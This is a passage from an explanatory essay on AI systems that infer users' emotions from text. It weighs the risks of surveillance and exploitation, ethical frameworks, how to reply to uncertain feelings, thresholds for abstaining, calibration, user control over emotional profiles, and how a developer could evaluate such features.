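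Accurate readings would also be more useful to people with bad intentions. Ong reports that Henry Kautz, another computer scientist at the conference where Russell spoke, warned that states could target and suppress dissidents using AI that infers moods and beliefs. Partnership on AI's *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence* warns that automating the ability to read or control emotions would affect political power and individual rights. Experiments haven't shown that correctly inferring an emotion makes an AI more persuasive, but governments could use these inferences to monitor people without persuading them of anything.

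The following made-up cases show how the harm depends on the use as well as the accuracy.

| What the system does | If the reading is wrong | If the reading is right |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant explains a problem more slowly to a user who seems confused | She reads an explanation she didn't need | She understands the problem |
| An employer's software lists resentful staff | A contented employee loses a promotion | An employee loses a promotion over a feeling she kept to herself |
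| A companion app makes a paid offer when a user seems lonely | She ignores the offer | She buys something she would normally refuse |
| A government searches messages for anger at officials | The police question someone who wasn't angry | The police question a critic |

With crisis alarms, greater accuracy was always better because a correct reading helped the user and a wrong one could harm her. But greater accuracy makes her worse off whenever a correct reading would hurt her more than a wrong one, as can happen when it allows someone to exploit her. If she loses 10 units from the companion app's offer when she really is lonely and 1 unit when she isn't, her average loss is 5.5 units at 50% accuracy and 9.1 at 90%.

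Emotion detection can do harm even when it is inaccurate. *More Than a Feeling*, an essay in the magazine Real Life, argues that the technology doesn't work but "will try to change your behavior anyway". Workers who know that software is scoring their mood may force themselves to smile, even if the scores are wrong.

### Positions between a ban and free use

Several researchers would allow some emotion inference under conditions. In *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, Mohammad (2022) sets out fifty considerations for people who build or use these systems, including text-based ones. He thinks the technology can enable both enormous progress and great harm, and he wants developers to ask, before they build anything, why they should automate the task. He doesn't give a verdict on each use, and he says that no "objective" or "correct" ethics sheet exists.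 The sheet can therefore help a team find problems it has overlooked, but it can't stop the team from going ahead despite them.

Ong is more specific about who must do what. His framework covers systems that recognise emotion from language as well as from faces, and it assigns a main duty to each of two parties:

- **Provable beneficence.** The developer must show that the system benefits the people whose emotions it reads, and that the benefit outweighs the cost to them. This requires scientific validity, little bias, results that hold for new groups of people, and openness about the system's limits.
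- **Responsible stewardship.** The operator, meaning the organisation that deploys the system, must use it for a purpose defined in advance, check what actually happens, protect people's data and obtain consent.

Ong gives the example of a bank that analyses customers' emotions to improve its service and later uses the same data to predict whether they will repay loans. The second use may be invalid even if the first worked, and the customers never agreed to it. An assistant's note that a user "gets upset about rework" could create the same problems if a company saved it to improve replies and later used it to choose advertisements.

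A strict reading of provable beneficence would greatly restrict assistants today, because researchers haven't separated the benefit of inferring everyday emotions from the benefit of warmth and good advice. Ong's division of duties is also a weaker check when one company both develops and operates an assistant. He suggests outside scientific review and internal "consumer advocates" who argue for the people whose emotions the system reads. He leaves open how to weigh the two sides' interests when they conflict, as in hiring.

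Goffin and Archer accept that emotionally aware AI can be useful, but in *Don't go reading my emotions* (2025) they warn that it could alienate people from their own emotions and lead to "emotional imperialism", in which a dominant group treats its own emotional norms as the correct ones. For example, an assistant might tell an autistic user that her bluntly worded message sounds angry. It might be right about how most readers would hear the message, but it could still teach her that her way of writing is wrong. Testing the assistant against observers' labels wouldn't reveal this harm.

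People who build emotion-aware systems put more weight on what computers can't do without emotional abilities. Rosalind Picard, whose 1997 book *Affective Computing* gave the field its name, described its aim as "giving emotional abilities to computers", which she argued they need to interact naturally and intelligently with people. According to Royer, critics objected that her approach neglected how emotions change within relationships and cultures. Cowen argues that AI should improve people's wellbeing, which requires some way to measure how they feel. Both Cowen and Picard have had commercial interests in the technology; Picard co-founded the face-reading company Affectiva. Those interests are a reason to check their evidence carefully, but don't make their arguments wrong.

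### Which disagreements could research settle?

Researchers can measure how often an assistant's inferences match users' own reports, and whether the errors fall mainly on particular groups. They can also test whether users do better when an assistant adapts to their feelings, and whether accurate inferences make sales offers harder to refuse. Picard and Crawford might disagree less if they had those results. Researchers could also partly test Prégent's prediction about apologies by showing people a readout of the other person's feelings and seeing whether they still forgive.

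Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same results. Ekman's theory supports reading emotions from faces more than Barrett's does, and he helped develop early versions of the technology. Yet he now considers the technology a serious threat to privacy that needs heavy regulation, according to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*. Cowen also thinks expressions carry a lot of information about feelings, and he sells systems that interpret them. They disagree about both what such systems can detect and how to protect people from them.

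Measurements cannot determine how much right people have to keep unspoken feelings private, or how many users an assistant may question needlessly for each crisis it notices. Even testing accuracy involves a value judgment when a user and an observer disagree about what the user feels. Researchers who treat the user's own report as the standard do so partly because she has the best evidence of her feelings, and partly because they think she should have the final say about them.

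## How can an assistant respond to feelings it cannot be sure of?

Even if users have the final say about their feelings, an assistant often has to reply before they have mentioned any. The user who learned that her figures were old and typed "Fine. I'll redo the whole report tonight" may be frustrated, or she may just be stating a plan. The table gives four possible replies.

| Reply | If she is frustrated | If she isn't |
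|---|---|---|
| Answers only the content: "Start with the tables. I'll list every sentence that cites an old figure." | She gets help but may find it cold | She gets what she wanted |
| Asserts a feeling: "You're frustrated, and I don't blame you. Start with the tables." | She may feel understood, or exposed if she was hiding it | She has to correct the assistant or let the mistake stand |
| Offers a tentative reading: "That sounds frustrating to find out so late. Start with the tables." | She may feel understood and can ignore the remark | She reads a sentence she didn't need |
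| Asks: "Do you want to redo all of it, or only the parts with old figures?" | She can say she's fed up, or cut the work down | She answers a useful question but has to write another message |

No experiment seems to have compared these four replies from an AI assistant. The closest evidence is about people at work. In *Emotional acknowledgment* (2021), Yu, Berg and Zlatev studied comments on another person's visible emotion, such as "You seem upset." Stanford GSB's *All the Feels* (2021) reports that across six studies, people trusted those who made such comments more than those who didn't. A remark about the feeling ("You looked upset after that meeting") also earned more trust than one about the situation ("It looked like the meeting went poorly"). Telling an unhappy person that she seemed happy reduced trust, but telling a happy person that she seemed upset did almost no harm.

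If this held for assistants, they could mention frustration on weak evidence. But Yu and colleagues think the remark builds trust because whoever makes it, such as an employee's manager, may then have to spend time and effort dealing with the distress. An assistant can write "You seem upset" to a million people without any such commitment. The studies also dealt with visible cues such as frowns, which a typed message lacks. And some users of the companion app PAIR disliked remarks about their feelings. One told Quan and colleagues that when the app presented an obvious restatement as a deep insight, it "felt like it was provoking me".

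There is better evidence for asking the user. *ASIDE* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites 25 experiments in which people understood someone more accurately after getting that person's perspective directly, but not after being told to imagine it. Fourteen of PAIR's 19 users said its follow-up questions helped it understand them, though it misunderstood one user's situation and then asked about the wrong things. In reply to the message about the report, asking how much to redo is better than asking "How are you feeling?" because the answer helps with the work whatever her mood.

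### When to make no judgment

An assistant can abstain from judging a feeling when the evidence is too weak. To do this consistently, it needs a rule for what counts as too weak. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) tested such a rule on programs that predict whether a speaker's emotion is about to change from what it was when they last spoke. Predicting a change is a different task from interpreting a message, but a developer could use the same kind of rule for both.

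The program gives each prediction a confidence between 0.5 and 1, and abstains if the confidence is below a threshold. The developer sets the threshold on held-out conversations, which played no part in training the program:

1. For each possible threshold, the developer discards the predictions below it and calculates what share of the rest are wrong in each conversation. A conversation with no predictions left counts as zero.
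2. A higher threshold can increase this share by removing a correct prediction. The developer therefore uses the largest share found at that threshold or any higher one.
3. The developer averages these shares over all *n* conversations to get *R*, and chooses the lowest threshold for which

(*n* · *R* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

Here α is the error level the developer will accept. The added 1 is a safety margin, equivalent to one more conversation in which every prediction is wrong. If no threshold meets the condition, the program always abstains.

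The rule guarantees that the expected share of wrong predictions in a new conversation is at most α, if the conversation is of the same kind as the held-out ones. Because the share is counted as zero when the program makes no predictions, the guarantee doesn't limit how often the program is wrong when it makes one.

Suppose a program is no better than a coin flip. The developer tests it on 99 conversations, with one prediction in each, and sets α at 10%.

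| Threshold | Predictions left | Wrong | (Wrong + 1) / 100 | Error rate among predictions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 30 | 31% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 32 | 16 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 16 | 8 | 9% | 50% |

Only the threshold of 0.9 meets the condition. At that threshold, the guarantee holds even though half of the program's predictions are wrong, because the program abstains in the other 83 conversations.

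Something similar happened in one of the paper's tests, on dialogue from a television series. With the error limit α set at 10%, the average error was 7.7% across all conversations but 57% in those where the program made at least one prediction. It made a prediction at only about 2% of its opportunities. The test set had 68 usable conversations, so the 57% is imprecise. On a larger collection of everyday dialogues, the two error rates were 8.6% and 15.4%. Abstaining also made the program miss most emotional changes. When Wen and colleagues applied the 10% limit to its alarms about changes, it caught 6% of the real changes in the everyday dialogues, down from 66%.

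A developer who wants users to trust the remark "You sound frustrated" therefore has to measure how often users say it is wrong.

Developers also can't assume that a model's stated confidence is a reliable guide to when it should abstain. Wen and colleagues asked two open models to make the same kind of prediction and say how confident they were. Dropping the least confident predictions improved one model's results in all six comparisons but worsened the other's in all six.

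### Labels, distributions and descriptions

If an assistant uses a reading of the user's emotion, the form of that reading affects how much uncertainty it can express. A single label, such as "frustrated" for the message about the report, is easy to test but leaves out every alternative. The reading could instead be a distribution, such as 45% frustrated, 35% neutral and 20% tired, or a written description, such as "Agrees in one word, then announces a plan. May be annoyed about the wasted work, or may just have decided."

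*ETHICMIND* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses descriptions of emotion because they can express mixed states such as "ashamed but defensive". At each turn, the system describes the user's emotion, identifies any ethical risk, and plans a strategy before writing the reply. When GPT-4o wrote the replies, the system raised their average empathy score from 6.99 to 7.35. But GPT-4o also scored the replies, a program simulated the users, and the gain was measured for the whole system, not the descriptions alone. Descriptions are also hard to compare with a threshold, and fluent wording can make a weak guess sound well founded.

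A distribution over emotions is useful only if its percentages reflect how uncertain the emotion is. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* compared how much four models' repeated answers about Reddit comments varied with how much human readers' labels did. The models' uncertainty was only weakly related to the readers' disagreement, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.24. An older, smaller model trained on labelled comments of this kind reached 0.47. Three of the four models also chose "disapproval" too often and "neutral" too rarely. A model with this bias may read annoyance into "Fine" when there is none. The four models were fairly small, so larger ones may do better.

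A system can also predict a distribution over attitudes for its reply instead of over the user's feelings. In *EmoStance*, Jin, Ge and Tian (2026) trained a system to predict a mix of suitable attitudes for the next reply, such as reassurance or gentle concern. In blind comparisons where people had a preference, they chose its replies 62% of the time. This approach makes sense because several replies can suit the same message. But the training data came from language models' votes about each message, and the models' disagreements may not resemble people's.

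A developer could use a distribution to decide whether the assistant should mention a feeling at all, and a description to help it choose its words.

### Confidence, agreement and being right

In *The Machine Is Certain*, Kim imagines a system that labels the message "Fine. It is what it is" as sadness with 97% confidence. That number could be accurate in the sense that readers would call 97% of similar messages sad, but the person who wrote this one might be relieved.

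Agreement between readers can also mislead. Suppose half of all readers would call a message frustrated and half would call it neutral. Three randomly chosen readers would still all agree a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³), and a model trained on their labels would learn to treat some ambiguous messages as clear. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) separates uncertainty that more readers would remove from disagreement that would remain with any number of readers. This lasting disagreement tends to look smaller than it is when there are few readers.

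Inoshita uses this result to argue for affective sovereignty, the principle that people have the final say about what their own emotions mean. The argument adds the moral premise that nobody should treat a system's output as the authoritative answer about something the system can't recover even in principle. The person who has the emotion also knows more about its context than the system does, so she should have the final say.

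Disagreement between readers is an imperfect measure of uncertainty about what a user feels, because she may know she is relieved while readers are split between sadness and anger. Their disagreement shows that asking more readers won't settle what she feels, but asking her might.

Kim, who developed the concept of affective sovereignty, doesn't want people's right to the final say about their feelings to depend on the limits of measurement, because it would then shrink as systems became more accurate. Kim accepts that people can be wrong about their own feelings, but wants them to be able to reject a system's label and have the system then behave differently. This version of the right is easier to defend, but it doesn't let users decide what help an assistant may offer. If a user who has hinted at suicide says she is fine, the assistant can stop calling her distressed and still give her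 the number of a crisis line.

### What users could control

Kim designed a system that asks the user how she feels, instead of telling her, when it is uncertain or when its next step would go against her preferences. The user can then confirm its reading, correct it or decline to answer. According to *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, the system then contradicted what users said they felt less often (14.1%, down from 32.4%) and repeated corrected mistakes less often (13.2%, down from 36.4%). However, the users were simulated, and the system left about 70% of decisions to them. Kim sees this as respect, but a real user would probably get tired of being asked about her feelings so often. An assistant that just helps with the report also avoids overriding her view of her feelings.

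Zhang and colleagues tested a system with ten couples that showed people its inferences about their feelings and let them correct these. It replays a couple's past argument by text message, with thought bubbles showing what a language model thinks each partner was feeling. Participants made 142 decisions about inferences of their own feelings, accepting 65%, changing 30% and rejecting 6%. Even wrong inferences could be useful, because people may not know the right answer but, as one participant put it, "they know very clearly what is wrong".

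These figures don't show that the model was right 65% of the time, because participants had already told it their main emotion and what the argument was about. They also accepted 69% of the inferences about their partner, whose feelings they couldn't know directly, so some may have accepted whatever sounded plausible. Not everyone wants to see an assistant's reasoning about feelings. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), some people found a chatbot's visible, empathetic "thinking" supportive, but one wanted "simple direct responses, not a pop psych opinion".

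Sensing can be optional, as in the voice assistant Sympatheia, but Dindar and colleagues didn't test whether people want this option or benefit from it. An assistant can still infer emotions from words when its sensors are off.

A rule against keeping a lasting emotional profile would prevent notes such as "gets upset about rework", but it could also cause the assistant to lose users' corrections. PAIR kept a summary of up to 150 words about each user, covering recurring concerns, corrections and which advice had worked. It still lost some corrections, and 8 of the 37 mistakes that users pointed out involved its memory. The assistant could store the correction without the feeling, for example as "'Fine' means yes". The user should be able to see such a note, delete it and set an expiry date. Nobody seems to have tested whether an assistant with these limits helps people as well as one that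 keeps an emotional profile.

### An evaluation a developer could run

A developer could test these replies and controls with people who use the assistant for ordinary work as well as personal problems. Before seeing each reply, users would report what they felt and what they meant to express. They could first choose a combination of valence and activation and then an emotion word, as in *Scales, Reflections, and Conversations*.

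The assistant would then choose one of the four kinds of reply at random, with the same facts and advice in each. The developer would need to check that the versions differ. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) did this by scoring the tone of two chatbots' replies. The chatbot meant to ignore emotion gave neutral replies to 63 of 68 messages, while the other matched the user's tone in 82 of 91.

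Afterwards, users would say whether the reply helped and whether they would have preferred it without the remark or question about their feelings. The developer could use these answers to estimate how much harm mistakes do in each kind of reply. Suppose that, compared with a reply that answers only the content, a correct remark about frustration scores 1 point higher, a wrong tentative remark scores 1 point lower, and a wrong assertion scores 3 points lower. If the assistant is right 60% of the time, tentative remarks would gain 0.2 points on average, while assertions would lose 0.6. Assertions would be better than answering only the content if the assistant were right more than 75% of the time.

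The developer should run the test in several cultures, with messages that people wrote in their own language, and report results for each group separately. Each group may need its own threshold for abstaining, because Wen and colleagues found that rules for when to make a prediction didn't transfer reliably between collections of conversations.

Users' ratings can't reveal every problem, because people may like a reply that flatters them or makes them angrier. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) scores replies separately for validating a feeling, amplifying it and endorsing the user's view of events. "That sounds frustrating" validates the feeling, while "It's outrageous that nobody told you" also amplifies the anger and endorses the user's view.

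The developer also needs to check that emotional messages don't make the answers less accurate, as happened with models trained to be warm. *How Human is AI?* (2026) had people praise, blame or get angry at ChatGPT during tasks to test whether this changed the quality of its answers. In the report example, the developer could send the same spreadsheet with a calm message and with a resentful one. Both replies should identify the same outdated figures and be equally clear about any mistakes the user made herself.

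The test has to include enough replies to measure how often the assistant's remarks about feelings are wrong. If the assistant mentions a feeling in 2% of replies, 1,000 replies will contain only about 20 such remarks. If two of those are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%.
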